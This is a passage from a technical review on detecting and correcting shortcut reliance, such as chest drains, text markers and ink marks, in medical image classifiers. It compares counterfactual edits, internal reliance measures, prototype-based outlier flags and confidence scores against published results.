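For each patch, an attention head computes a vector called the value, and its output is the sum of these values weighted by attention. A patch that gets little attention can therefore contribute more than one that gets a lot, if its value is large enough. Suppose a head gives 35% of its attention to a corner patch whose value has length 0.02, and 5% to a lung patch whose value has length 1.0. The corner patch's contribution then has length 0.007 and the lung patch's has length 0.05, about seven times as much.

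Transformers often direct large amounts of attention to patches with almost no content, which researchers call attention sinks. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that sinks in vision transformers often fall on plain background or other uninformative areas. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) describes experiments on models that process images and text together, in which removing a sink changed the attention map but left the models' answers nearly the same.

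L8H10 may not be a typical sink, because it seems to attend more to high-contrast corners than to plain ones. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) defines a sink by the attention it gets from many positions in the image, but Muhumuza and Kalenzi looked at attention from only one vector. They also did not report the values. Their main analysis therefore establishes where a head attends in a network that does not make diagnoses, but not whether that network relies on text or whether a diagnostic network would.

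### Removing the cue from the image

Removing the text from the X-ray and checking whether the pneumonia logit changes settles whether the classifier uses the text. This removes the signal from every component at once, so redundancy can't hide its effect. For example, suppose two classifiers each give a logit of 2.0. In the first, three heads detect the text, and any one of them is enough to add the full 1.0 that the text contributes. In the second, the same heads detect the text, but nothing later uses their output. Disabling one head leaves both logits at 2.0, while removing the text lowers only the first, to 1.0.

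| Classifier | Original logit | One head removed | Text removed from image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the text redundantly | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Does not use the text | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Muhumuza and Kalenzi did not run this test, although they had two diagnostic classifiers and 200 X-rays with the corner inpainted. They measured the effect of inpainting only on attention. A full test would also inpaint an equally large area without text, to check that inpainting itself doesn't change the diagnosis. They instead propose fine-tuning one network on images with text and another on images without it. That would show whether training on text encourages the behaviour, but a diagnosis might still not depend on it.

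DeGrave's team ran a test of this kind on chest X-rays by swapping laterality markers between images. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) did the reverse, removing the disease and keeping the cue. It used an image generator with two masks, one marking the area to change and one marking the area to preserve. Without the second mask, the generator may erase the drain along with the pneumothorax, because it has learned from hospital data that the two tend to appear together.

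They edited the pneumothorax out of 628 X-rays and left the chest drains in place. The original test set had only 16 images with a drain and no pneumothorax. In a second test, they removed signs of COVID-19 from 2,774 X-rays and kept everything else, including the laterality markers. None of the edited images showed the condition being tested for, so the right answer was always "no". The table gives accuracy in percent.

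| Classifier | Ordinary test images | Disease removed, cue kept |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, trained where drains nearly always accompany it | 93.3 | 17.9 |
| Pneumothorax, also trained to outline the disease and drains | 93.7 | 81.7 |
| COVID-19, positive and negative cases from different sources | 99.1 | 5.5 |
| COVID-19, both from the same source | 74.4 | 76.0 |

The first pneumothorax classifier still diagnosed the condition in 82% of the patients who no longer had it. The other classifiers did much better on the same edited images, so flaws in the editing can't explain most of the drop. The COVID-19 result, however, doesn't show which cue the classifier used. The edited images kept the text, the field of view and other traces of their source, and the classifier could have used any of them.

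Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, proposed removing or adding only the suspected cue, such as a pacemaker, drain or ruler, and measuring how much the classifier's confidence changes. To validate the method, they trained classifiers on data in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the positive cases had the cue. Editing the cue should change confidence most in the classifier trained on the 100% data. Applied to a single X-ray, the same procedure measures how much that prediction relies on a cue such as a drain.

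The weak point of all these tests is that the edit may change more than the cue. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) check their edits with separate classifiers. When they edited images to change only whether the X-ray beam appeared to enter from the front or the back, the checking classifier agreed with the original label for pleural effusion in 72.6% of images. Some of the disagreement may be the checking classifier's mistakes, but some edits may also have altered the signs of disease.

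### Measuring reliance inside the network

One can also change the feature inside the network, which avoids having to produce a realistic image. Fel's team, at the interpretability company Goodfire, describes several ways of doing this in a paper from November 2026. They choose a layer with activations z and find the direction v, of length 1, along which the activations move when the feature changes. If s(z) is the logit, two of their measures are

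gradient: ∇s(z)·v

deletion: s(z) − s(z − (z·v)v)

The gradient measures how fast the logit would rise if the feature became slightly stronger. Deletion measures how far the logit falls when the feature is removed from this case. In a linear classifier with weights w, if the feature's strength varies between images, both are zero for every image exactly when w·v = 0, as in the example with units A and B.

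In other networks, the gradient and deletion can disagree. Suppose a drain adds its strength to the logit up to a maximum of 1.0, and the drain in one X-ray has a strength of 2.0. The gradient is zero, because a slightly stronger drain would make no difference, but deleting the drain lowers the logit by 1.0. For an X-ray without a drain, deletion gives zero, but the gradient is positive because adding a drain would raise the logit. Deletion is therefore better for checking whether a particular diagnosis relied on the drain.

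The result depends heavily on the direction, and the direction that best detects a feature is often the wrong one for measuring reliance on it. Suppose unit P responds to drains and ribs, and unit Q responds only to ribs. The best drain detector subtracts Q from P to cancel out the ribs, so its direction is (1, −1). But adding a drain changes only P, so the activations move along (1, 0). If the logit is P + Q, it stays constant along the first direction, which wrongly suggests that the network doesn't rely on drains, but it rises along the second. Fel and colleagues therefore use the average difference between activations with and without the feature.

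### Auditing sparse features for drains

The same paper applies these measures to pneumothorax and drains in CheXpert. The researchers built a training set of 1,152 patients, half with both a pneumothorax and a drain and half with neither, so that drains predicted the label perfectly. They used RAD-DINO to turn each X-ray into 768 numbers and trained only a linear classifier on those numbers. The test set had 25 patients for each of the four combinations of pneumothorax and drain. They report accuracy on the combination where the classifier did worst.

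Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%. The same kind of classifier, trained on data balanced between the four groups, reached 56.0%. Training on the original data with an added penalty, proportional to the square of the measured reliance on drains, closed most of this gap when the drain direction came from labelled images.

They also tried to find the shortcut without naming it in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features on RAD-DINO's output and kept the 120 features that best separated the two classes. They then showed a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, the five X-rays that activated each feature most strongly, with the active areas highlighted, and had it rate the feature from 0 to 10. With instructions mentioning that every pneumothorax in the training data came with a drain, they selected 24 features. With instructions to look only for cues that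 are not evidence of pneumothorax, they selected 38, including 18 of the first 24. Besides drains, the selected features responded to electrode leads, burned-in text and image borders.

The researchers used these features to derive up to eight directions to penalise. With several versions of the penalty, the classifier matched or outperformed the one trained on balanced data. This suggests that the audit found cues the classifier had relied on, because reducing that reliance improved results for patients in whom drain and disease did not coincide.

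The evidence is weaker for the claim that the directions needed no drain labels. The team computed them from 600 X-rays that it had already balanced using drain labels, and chose its settings by worst-group accuracy on validation images, which also requires those labels. The test groups are also small. An accuracy of 56% on 25 patients has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 37% to 73%, so beating it by a few points is weak evidence of improvement. An accuracy of 56% in the worst group is also poor, since guessing would give about 50%.

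RAD-DINO stayed frozen throughout the experiment, so a given X-ray produced the same 768 numbers for the classifier that relied on drains and for the repaired one. An activation profile made from these numbers could not distinguish the two classifiers. The Mahalanobis distance could differ only when they predicted different classes and so compared the X-ray with different reference cases. To capture what a classifier relies on, a profile has to include the weights that follow the activations, or the effect of changing the activations.

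A network can hold information without relying on it even when its weights are not frozen. In a test on bird photographs, the background perfectly predicted the species group during training. Worst-group accuracy was 51.6% with ordinary training and between 93% and 97.7% with the penalties. With three of the penalties, including the gradient penalty, a probe could still detect the background almost perfectly.

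### The same output by another route

If a diagnosis stays the same after an edit, a test of reliance can't show whether the network reached it by the same computation as before or by a different one. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, call the second case "pathway rerouting".

A standard test of saliency maps starts from a blank image and restores the pixels that the map ranks as most important. A map scores well if the original class probability returns quickly. On ResNet50, a program that searches directly for the ranking with the best score reached 0.849 out of 1, compared with at most 0.566 for established methods.

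To find out how the network produced these outputs, they identified the channels that had supported the original prediction by switching off channels one at a time, always choosing the one that lowered the class probability most, until that probability had halved. They then repeated the test with those channels off. The optimised rankings kept 79% of their score on VGG16 and 82% on ResNet50, while the other methods kept only 36% to 46%. Switching off the same number of random channels made almost no difference. The images partly restored using the optimised rankings therefore produced the right class largely through channels other than those that had supported the original prediction.

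In another check, the search still produced the target class in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the network, when run on completely black images. Zhang and McMillan could mostly prevent both effects by blocking changes that moved the network's activations away from their original values.

This was a deliberate search for extreme cases in everyday photographs, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary edit to an X-ray causes rerouting. Zhang and McMillan also note that switching off channels can put a network into an unnatural state. On a vision transformer, a version of the test that masked image patches did not distinguish the optimised rankings from those produced by two established methods.

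Rerouting still limits what one can conclude from an unchanged diagnosis. Suppose a network's pneumothorax logit is the larger of two signals, 1.9 from the lung edge and 2.0 from the drain. The drain determines the original output, but removing it lowers the logit only to 1.9, because the lung edge then determines the output. The small drop makes it look as if the network hardly relies on the drain. Removing the lung edge instead, as Pérez-García's team did, leaves the logit at 2.0 and shows that the drain alone is enough for the diagnosis.

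Recording an internal profile before and after removing the drain could help here. In this example, the logit barely changes, but its source switches from the drain to the lung edge. A relevance profile from the layer with those two signals would show this switch.

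## When the shortcut is the usual pattern

Even if a profile records exactly what a network relied on, the method still has to compare it with reference cases. If the network used a shortcut to classify many of those cases, the method treats the shortcut as normal.

### How a contaminated reference set changes the flags

In the earlier example with two concepts, adding a second prototype with shares of 0.15 for the pleural line and 0.55 for the drain makes the drain-driven X-ray look normal. The X-ray's squared distance to the nearest prototype falls from 80 to 1.25, below the threshold of 6.0, so a method that uses this distance no longer flags it.

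PCX's log-likelihood also depends on how many training cases belong to each prototype, so PCX flags a larger fraction of the cases in a small group. Suppose that developers set the threshold so that 95% of the training cases pass, and that the two clouds have the same shape and don't overlap. With two concepts, each cloud then supplies half of the flags, or 2.5% of all cases, whatever its size, as long as it holds more cases than that.

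| Share of training cases decided from a drain | Pleural-line cases flagged | Drain cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | Nearly all |
| 5% | 2.6% | 50% |
| 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| 95% | 50% | 2.6% |

Contamination of only 5% halves the detection rate. In Oakden-Rayner's test set, 80% of pneumothoraces had a drain. If a network used the drain in 80% of cases, PCX would flag predictions made from the disease four times as often as predictions made from a drain.

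The result differs with a single prototype, which Dreyer and colleagues used in their OOD tests. When 80% of the cases are drain cases, the one cloud covers both groups. The squared distance is 2.8 for the X-ray that the network classified from the disease and 0.05 for the one it classified from the drain, so PCX flags neither. At 95%, the distances are 12.3 and 0.07, and PCX flags only the X-ray classified from the disease.

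### Prototypes that rest on the wrong thing

Dreyer's team found a real example in the ImageNet class "carton", where the prototype's most characteristic concept is a grey Chinese watermark that covers the whole picture. A carton photographed without the watermark therefore differs from the prototype in that concept. An outlier score would not have revealed the watermark, because the score treats it as typical.

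Wrong labels can contaminate a prototype too. ImageNet's "tiger cat" class contains many pictures of tigers, and in one network the prototype nearest to a correctly classified picture of a sleeping tiger cat was a tiger. The picture got a low likelihood, though the tigers were probably not the only cause, since the cat's closed eyes and the jaguar-print blanket it lay on also contributed. In the class "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet, the problem came from random cropping during training, which had removed some soldiers' heads from the images. One of the class's eight prototypes represented men in uniform with no visible helmet.

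In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced the same problem with recordings of the heart's electrical activity (ECGs). They added a constant signal to the first second of one channel in half of the recordings labelled with a thickened left ventricle. The network learned to use the signal, and the altered recordings formed a compact group that did not stand out as unusual. PCX gave the group its own prototype, which covered 50% of the test cases for that diagnosis, the same share that the researchers had altered.

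Inspecting each prototype before using it as a standard worked for the carton and the ECGs, but it can fail. For enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, no prototype clearly represented pacemakers. One channel that seems to respond to pacemakers and similar objects had high relevance in all the prototypes, so comparing them with each other would not have exposed it. In an endoscopy experiment, Pahde's team stamped a date and time on 10% of the images with disease and trained a vision transformer on them. None of the network's prototypes focused mainly on the timestamp, and medically relevant features dominated. Yet the network depended heavily on the timestamp, since adding it to every test image cut accuracy from 93% to 42%.

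### Reveal2Revise

Reveal2Revise is a procedure for finding and correcting shortcuts in a trained network. The 2025 paper extends it with semi-automatic ways to label the affected images, and tests it on four medical datasets.

| Data | Number of cases | Artefacts already present | Artefact added by the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin images (ISIC2019) | 25,331 | Plasters, rulers, ink marks, reflections | Black microscope circle in 20% of melanomas |
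| Endoscopy (HyperKvasir) | 10,662 | Insertion tubes | Timestamp in 10% of images with disease |
| Chest X-rays (part of CheXpert) | 28,878 | Pacemakers | Extra brightness in 10% of enlarged hearts |
| ECGs (PTB-XL) | 21,837 | None studied | Constant signal in 50% of thickened left ventricles |

The procedure has five steps:

1. Compute the relevances for all images of one class, group images with similar relevances, and have people look at the groups that stand apart. Do the same for channels that the network uses in similar ways.
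2. Train a linear classifier to separate the activations of images with the artefact from those without it. Its weights give a direction h that represents the artefact.
3. Score every other image by hᵀa(x), where a(x) is the image's activations. People check the highest-scoring images, correct the labels, and repeat step 2.
4. Multiply each activation by its entry in h and trace the result back to the pixels, which gives a map of where the artefact is.
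5. Correct the network and test it again.

The groups found in the first step depend on which relevances are used. Grouping by maps of relevant pixels brought together the melanoma images that contained a microscope circle, because the circle is always in the same place, but left the images with rulers scattered, since a ruler can lie anywhere. Grouping by relevances from the third of the network's four blocks brought the ruler images together too. The same kind of search showed that the network used plasters as a sign of ordinary moles, and reflections and ink marks as signs of benign keratosis, a harmless growth.

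The scores in step 3 ranked images well when computed from a suitable layer. For plasters and rulers, the AUROC was at least 0.97 in every network and layer tested. For pacemakers in VGG16, it rose from 0.70 at the fourth convolutional layer to 0.98 at the tenth. Pahde and colleagues also checked high-scoring images that had no artefact label and found rulers, pacemakers and ink that earlier annotators had missed.

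Locating the artefact was less reliable. In ResNet50, up to 74% of the traced relevance fell inside the timestamp. For the microscope circle, the overlap between the computed and true areas never exceeded 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the networks responded only to the circle's edge.

The researchers compared several corrections. RRR retrains the network with a penalty for reacting to pixels inside the artefact's area. RR-ClArC instead penalises changes in the output along the direction h. Reactive P-ClArC removes the artefact's direction from the activations without retraining, but only for images that seem to contain the artefact. The table gives the accuracy in percent after the researchers added the artefact to every test image.

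| Network and correction | Skin, microscope circle | Endoscopy, timestamp | Chest X-ray, brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, none | 28 | 62 | 44 |
| ResNet50, RRR | 51 | 82 | – |
| ResNet50, RR-ClArC | 76 | 96 | 79 |
| ResNet50, reactive P-ClArC | 60 | 92 | 76 |
| Vision transformer, none | 27 | 42 | 25 |
| Vision transformer, RRR | 59 | 54 | – |
| Vision transformer, RR-ClArC | 31 | 42 | 31 |
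| Vision transformer, reactive P-ClArC | 30 | 42 | 32 |

RR-ClArC nearly repaired ResNet50 on two of the three datasets and hardly affected its accuracy on ordinary images. It barely helped the vision transformer, even though it reduced the measured sensitivity along h to 0.00 on all three datasets. The transformer evidently still used the artefact in a way that h did not capture, so checking only the sensitivity would have wrongly suggested that the correction had worked.

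Corrections can also remove useful features that overlap with the artefact's direction. Applying P-ClArC to every image reduced VGG16's accuracy on ordinary skin images from 85% to 42%, while the reactive version kept it at 84%.

The researchers reported correction results only for artefacts they had added themselves, so they knew exactly which images contained them. They found and located rulers, plasters and pacemakers, but did not report correcting a network for these. Correcting a network also changes how it computes its answers, so a hospital would have to rebuild the reference profiles afterwards.

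### What other audits need to know in advance

Reveal2Revise can begin without a suspected cue, but a person has to recognise the artefact in a group of images. Other audits use a list of words or labels instead.

| Audit | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Visual concept ranking | A list of concepts, sample images and access to the model's gradients | Positions in the image, and cues that no concept on the list describes |
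| OSCAR | Labels for a suspected attribute, a balanced training set and aligned images | Attributes that nobody suspected |
| ShortKit-ML | The network's internal vectors and labels for a suspected attribute | Whether the network relies on the attribute |

*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests long lists of concepts, including the 20,000 most common English words. A separate model rates how well each word fits each image. Linear regression then finds the direction in the audited model's activations that best predicts the rating, and the gradient measures how strongly the model's answer changes along that direction. For a model asked to tell normal from abnormal chest X-rays, one of the top concepts was "wiring", which responded to pacemaker wires and ECG leads.

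This method works fairly well even when the audit images are themselves contaminated. In one test with artificial images, a cue was evidence against the label during training but appeared with it in the audit images. The method got the direction of the cue's effect right in 92% of runs, compared with 18% for a method that only correlates concepts with the model's answers. This method failed on left versus right and top versus bottom, so it might miss a text marker whose position matters.

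Achara and colleagues' method, OSCAR, works without a visible cue. It compares three networks: the one under audit, one trained for the same diagnosis on balanced data, and one trained to predict the suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex. It ranks image regions by their average importance to each network. It then measures how closely the audited network's ranking matches the attribute network's, after removing what the balanced network's ranking explains.

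In one experiment, the audited network learned to detect pleural effusion from 10,000 chest X-rays. In all but 50 of them, patients with an effusion were women and patients without one were men. The remaining correlation was between 0.90 and 0.92 for ResNet50, and it moved towards zero as the team added more exceptions to this pattern. This is good evidence that the measure tracks reliance on sex, although it shows only which regions matter, not what the network detects there.

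*ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) combines more than 20 methods for detecting shortcuts and benchmarks 13 of them. Three of the 13 reported a shortcut every time on random data that contained none. Of the other ten, between three and five detected patients' sex in CheXpert, depending on the network. Linear probes detected sex but missed race, which several other methods detected. The toolkit mostly measures what information a network's vectors contain, and Cajas and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove the network relies on that information.

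Scanner traces that spread over the whole image are the hardest case for all of these audits, as the brightness experiment shows. In VGG16, the best single channel separated brightened X-rays from others with an AUROC of only 0.56 at the fourth convolutional layer, while a direction across many channels reached 1.0, but fitting that direction required knowing which images were brighter. Grouping the images by relevance also isolated the brightened ones, without such labels. However, the channels involved were hard to interpret, and an inspector who did not expect a difference in brightness might have seen only a group of ordinary X-rays.

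Image files usually record the scanner model, so a hospital could use it as the suspected attribute in OSCAR or ShortKit-ML. This approach would not help with an unrecorded difference, such as a change in how one department processes its images. OSCAR might also struggle with a trace that affects every region of an image equally, because it compares how networks rank regions.

### Building a reference set that people can trust

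When cleaning a reference set, it is simplest to exclude images that contain a known cue, but better to exclude cases by how much the network relied on such cues. Excluding every X-ray with a chest drain would remove some pneumothoraces that the network may have identified from the lung edge, and keep some X-rays that it may have classified from a text marker. Either method may leave few cases. If a hospital has 500 confirmed pneumothoraces and the network relied on drains in 80% of them, only 100 are left for estimating what is normal.

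Cleaning the training data is also imperfect. In *S²COPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026) trained a model without labels to describe images in words, and its descriptions revealed the coloured calibration patches in benign skin images. They used these descriptions to find and remove the affected training images. This caught 83.4% of the patches, and 95.5% of the images selected contained one. After retraining, adding a patch to malignant images still caused errors in 59.9% of cases, down from 74.9%.

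Suppose a hospital cleaned a reference set equally well, and 46% of its benign images had a patch before cleaning, as in the collection Nauta's team used. About 13% of the remaining images would still have a patch. If the network classified all of those images by the patch, the two-cloud calculation above implies that PCX would flag only about a fifth of patch-based predictions.

Developers can instead keep the bad pattern and label it. One of the prototypes for the ImageNet class "buckeye" showed whole trees instead of the nut, and Dreyer and colleagues suggest attaching a warning to predictions close to it. In the pneumothorax example, developers would label the prototype at 0.15 and 0.55 as "based on a drain". The drain-driven X-ray, at a squared distance of 1.25, would then trigger a warning about the drain. This works for common shortcuts, which an outlier score misses, but only if the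 shortcut has its own prototype, which the pacemakers did not.

But if 80% of positive predictions rely on a drain, either approach would attach warnings to most of them. Correcting the network or no longer using it would make more sense.

Pahde and colleagues recommend that developers and medical experts decide together which patterns are medically sound, since an unusual pattern can be valid reasoning that the network rarely uses. They need more than a concept's name to judge it. In Janizek's study, one concept that raised the predicted chance of skin cancer was named "Purpura/Petechiae", which means bleeding under the skin. The images that activated it most showed the blue and purple ink that doctors use to mark a spot for biopsy, but a dermatologist who saw only the name might have approved it as a real skin finding. When the team drew similar ink marks on pictures of healthy skin, the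 model became more likely to classify the pictures as malignant.

The right decision can also depend on the diagnosis. A drain is not evidence of a pneumothorax, but the network should detect it for CheXpert's support devices label. A single list of forbidden cues would therefore be wrong for one of the two labels. Pahde's team notes that one can compute the artefact direction from relevances separately for each class, so the same concept can count as an artefact for one diagnosis and a valid feature for another.

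Other cues are harder to classify. In the skin network, a prototype for ordinary moles relied on red skin, but the redness might come from the patient's skin, the lighting or the camera. One model that Janizek and colleagues audited gave lower cancer probabilities for images of the face and scalp. A dermatologist may reasonably consider a lesion's location, but a model that relies on it too heavily could miss cancers in those areas.

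A decision made in one setting may not hold in another. Ink marks raised the predicted chance of cancer on both light and dark skin when the model received only the question. When the researchers added example cases to the prompt, the effect disappeared for light skin but remained for dark skin. Results can also vary between hospitals. Among patients without a finding on their chest X-ray, one of the 13 methods in ShortKit-ML detected sex in CheXpert, while five did in MIMIC-CXR, which comes from another hospital. Cajas and colleagues suggest differences in patients, labelling and image acquisition as likely causes. A hospital that adopts a network from elsewhere would therefore need to check the reference set against its own patients and scanners before trusting the absence of a flag.

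## Do the flags find wrong predictions?

Even with a sound profile and a clean reference set, a flag is worth a doctor's time only if flagged predictions are wrong more often than unflagged ones. Few of the results so far test this. For example, the AUROCs of CAPS and NERO measure only how well those methods detect kinds of images that the network never learned.

### Three things a warning score can detect

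Papers validate warning scores against different targets, and each target needs its own ground truth. Yet the papers often describe the scores as finding "unreliable predictions" in general.

| Target | Ground truth | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Images of a class the network never learned | Classes held out of training | Whether the score finds mistakes on familiar classes |
| Predictions that use a known shortcut | Artefacts planted in or removed from the same images | Whether those predictions are wrong |
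| Wrong predictions | Expert labels | Whether the correct predictions rest on the disease |

Detecting unseen classes is easy to confuse with detecting errors, because a network that must choose among its known classes is always wrong about an unseen one. Unseen classes can also be very hard to detect. In *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020) trained a chest X-ray network on ten of the NIH collection's 14 findings and held out the other four: enlarged hearts, nodules, masses and pneumothorax. Many detectors could reject hand X-rays and side views of the chest, but no detector was significantly more accurate than guessing on the held-out findings.

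### Finding artefacts is not finding errors

In *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024) give the clearest comparison of the other two targets. They trained networks on skin photographs without rulers and breast ultrasound images without written annotations, then tested them on 478 images that had these artefacts. They also removed the artefact from each test image by hand, covering it with pixels from elsewhere in the same image. The table gives the AUROC in percent, first for detecting the artefact and then for detecting wrong predictions.

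| Data and network | Highest probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet18 | 49.3 / 64.0 | 76.9 / 62.1 |
| Skin, VGG16 | 51.9 / 62.0 | 72.5 / 57.8 |
| Ultrasound, ResNet18 | 55.8 / 66.3 | 77.1 / 52.7 |
| Ultrasound, VGG16 | 52.4 / 62.4 | 72.5 / 52.2 |

Confidence is better than the distance at finding errors in all four rows, although the distance is much better at finding artefacts. On ultrasound, the distance is barely better than chance at finding errors. It came from an early layer and used the nearest class, so it is not quite an out-of-pattern score, but the researchers report the same weakness at every layer.

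The edited images also revealed predictions that were right only because of the artefact. When Anthony and Kamnitsas discarded the low-confidence predictions, such cases made up a larger share of the remaining predictions on images with artefacts. A test of error detection counts these cases as successes for confidence and would count a flag on one as a false alarm, even though catching them is a main purpose of the flags. Anthony and Kamnitsas therefore suggest filtering by the distance first and then by confidence, which left fewer predictions, but more accurate ones that were less affected by artefacts.

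In a larger study, *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained networks on skin images without ink marks or colour charts and tested 40 detectors on images that had them. The study included PCX, the method that compares relevance profiles. The first AUROC in each cell is for artefacts whose colour differs from the lesion's, and the second is for artefacts of a similar colour.

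| Network and artefact | PCX | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, colour charts | 94.5 / 95.2 | 95.4 / 96.7 |
| ResNet18, ink | 64.8 / 75.6 | 63.6 / 77.0 |
| VGG16, colour charts | 71.0 / 71.2 | 74.1 / 74.4 |
| VGG16, ink | 63.2 / 78.3 | 52.4 / 80.0 |
| Vision transformer, colour charts | 55.5 / 55.8 | 91.2 / 91.5 |
| Vision transformer, ink | 56.8 / 60.5 | 69.4 / 79.5 |

Relevance profiles have no general advantage here, and on the vision transformer they are close to useless. The results in both columns are also inflated, because the researchers picked the best layer separately for each kind of artefact.

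An artefact's effect on accuracy had little to do with how easily a detector found it. Purple ink lowered the classifier's accuracy by 20 percentage points and black ink by 9, yet the Mahalanobis distance detected red ink more easily than either. Anthony and colleagues suggest that colour accounts for much of the normal variation inside the network, so the Mahalanobis distance can treat even a large colour change as normal.

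### Confidence is the score to beat

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt et al.) compared nine confidence scores on six medical datasets, and none of the advanced ones consistently beat the plain softmax probability. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* reached a similar result in a large comparison that also covered shifted images. *ShiftGuard* (2026) directly tested whether combining a feature distance with confidence helps find errors. On clean, familiar images, confidence-based scores without the distance matched or beat those with it on every measure. Adding the distance also made it harder to guarantee an error rate below 5% using a few hundred labelled images.

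Shin and Kim (2026) argue in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that a distance between last-layer activations mostly repeats the information in the confidence score, because training spreads images out along the directions that separate the classes, and the logits already measure those directions. In their experiments on a vision transformer, the distance's AUROC differed by 5.6 percentage points depending on whether the reference images came from the predicted class or the whole training set. Combining the distance with confidence reduced this difference to about 0.2 points.

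Their own method, CANARY, removes the 512 directions in which the training images vary most and measures the distance in the remaining ones. It compares each image with correctly classified training images of the predicted class, which is close to the definition of out-of-pattern reasoning. The combined score is

S = w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r

where s_m is the share of correctly classified validation images with no higher confidence, s_r is the share with a larger distance, and w is the weight on confidence. Suppose w is 0.8 and two X-rays both have an s_m of 0.6. If s_r is 0.5 for the first and 0.02 for the second, their scores are −0.55 and −1.19. The second X-ray's unusual features lower its score as much as a fall in s_m from 0.6 to 0.27 would.

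CANARY matched or improved on the AUROC of confidence in 379 of 385 combinations of network and shifted image collection, and the losses were tiny. This is good evidence that internal distances can add to what confidence provides. But the gains were small where confidence already worked well, at 0.42 and 0.08 percentage points for two versions of one transformer. The images were everyday photographs, and the method uses the distance to the 100th-nearest training image, which would be a problem for rare diagnoses. Replacing the removed directions with a sparse autoencoder made the distance about two points worse, because different features are active in different images of the same class.

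### The external validation study

The most direct medical test, from November 2026, used saliency maps instead of internal profiles. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on the NIH collection. They tested both on 21,834 other NIH X-rays, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Panels of three or five radiologists agreed on the labels for the Stanford and Hanoi X-rays, while software extracted the NIH labels from reports. Each network assessed 12 findings per X-ray, or eight for those from Stanford, and made 303,768 decisions in total.

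For each decision, the team computed the map's anatomical enrichment:

E = (share of the map inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the region covers)

If the chest covers half of the image and contains 80% of the map's total, E is 1.6. A map spread evenly over the image has an E of 1. Dividing by the chest's area matters because hospitals frame the chest differently.

The main analysis covered positive predictions, which the paper calls "flags". Between 47% and 66% of them were wrong, depending on the network and hospital. The team measured confidence by the margin, the distance in logits between a prediction and its decision threshold. They also measured how much the probability changed when they mirrored the X-ray. They fitted two error detectors to half of the NIH test patients, one using only these two measures and the other also using enrichment, and applied both unchanged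 to the other patients. The table gives the AUROC for ranking correct flags above wrong ones.

| Network and site | Margin alone | Enrichment alone | Detector without enrichment | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| DenseNet, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | 0.625 | −0.009 |
| DenseNet, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.669 | −0.023 |
| Transformer, NIH | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.661 | +0.000 |
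| Transformer, Stanford | 0.656 | 0.536 | 0.664 | +0.005 |
| Transformer, Hanoi | 0.681 | 0.522 | 0.676 | +0.002 |

The largest gain was 0.005, and the confidence intervals exclude a gain above 0.011 at any site. The classifier's confidence predicted errors only modestly well, but adding enrichment barely improved the predictions.

For the DenseNet in Hanoi, enrichment made the detector clearly worse. Among NIH predictions with similar confidence, the wrong ones had slightly more concentrated maps, so the detector learned to treat high enrichment as a sign of error. In Hanoi, the correct predictions had more concentrated maps. Two other saliency methods, LIME and SHAP, shifted in the same direction between these hospitals, so the reversal was not specific to Grad-CAM, the main method. Refitting the detector on labelled cases from Hanoi gave enrichment a positive weight, but the gain was still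 too small to distinguish from zero.

Much of the reversal probably comes from the mix of findings. Enrichment is typically about 1.9 for enlarged hearts and 1.3 to 1.4 for infiltration, a hazy area in the lung. Suppose a hospital has 100 positive predictions of each, and enrichment is always higher for the hearts but unrelated to correctness within either finding. The pooled AUROC is 0.80 if 80 of the heart predictions and 20 of the infiltration predictions are right, but 0.40 if 40 and 60 are right. In the study, the DenseNet's median AUROC within individual findings was 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi, so enrichment was nearly uninformative at both.

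Chapagai and colleagues also calculated how the error rate would change if a hospital kept only half of the positive predictions. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the DenseNet's 1,160 positive predictions were wrong. Keeping the half with the largest margins, meaning the most confident predictions, reduced this to 42.1% (about 244 of 580), while keeping the half with the highest enrichment reduced it only to 50.3% (about 292 of 580). Selecting by confidence would also set aside about a third of the 504 correct positive predictions. At NIH, selecting by enrichment gave a higher error rate than keeping every positive prediction.

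The results are less negative for missed findings. The DenseNet's maps were more concentrated when it missed a finding than when it correctly predicted that none was present, probably because many misses had strong evidence that fell just short of the threshold. The margin already captures most of this difference. But when the team refitted the detector with each new hospital's own labels, adding enrichment raised the AUROC for missed findings by 0.024 to 0.052 in three of the four combinations of network and new hospital. These weights differed from those at NIH, so a hospital would need its own labelled cases to benefit.

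### Why the DenseNet's map is a rearrangement of its score

The DenseNet's last convolutional layer produces 1,024 channels, each a grid of 10 by 10 positions. The network averages each channel over the grid, multiplies the averages by the class weights, and adds them up with a constant to get the logit. The class activation map does the same multiplication before the averaging:

M_c(u, v) = Σ_k w_kc × A_k(u, v)

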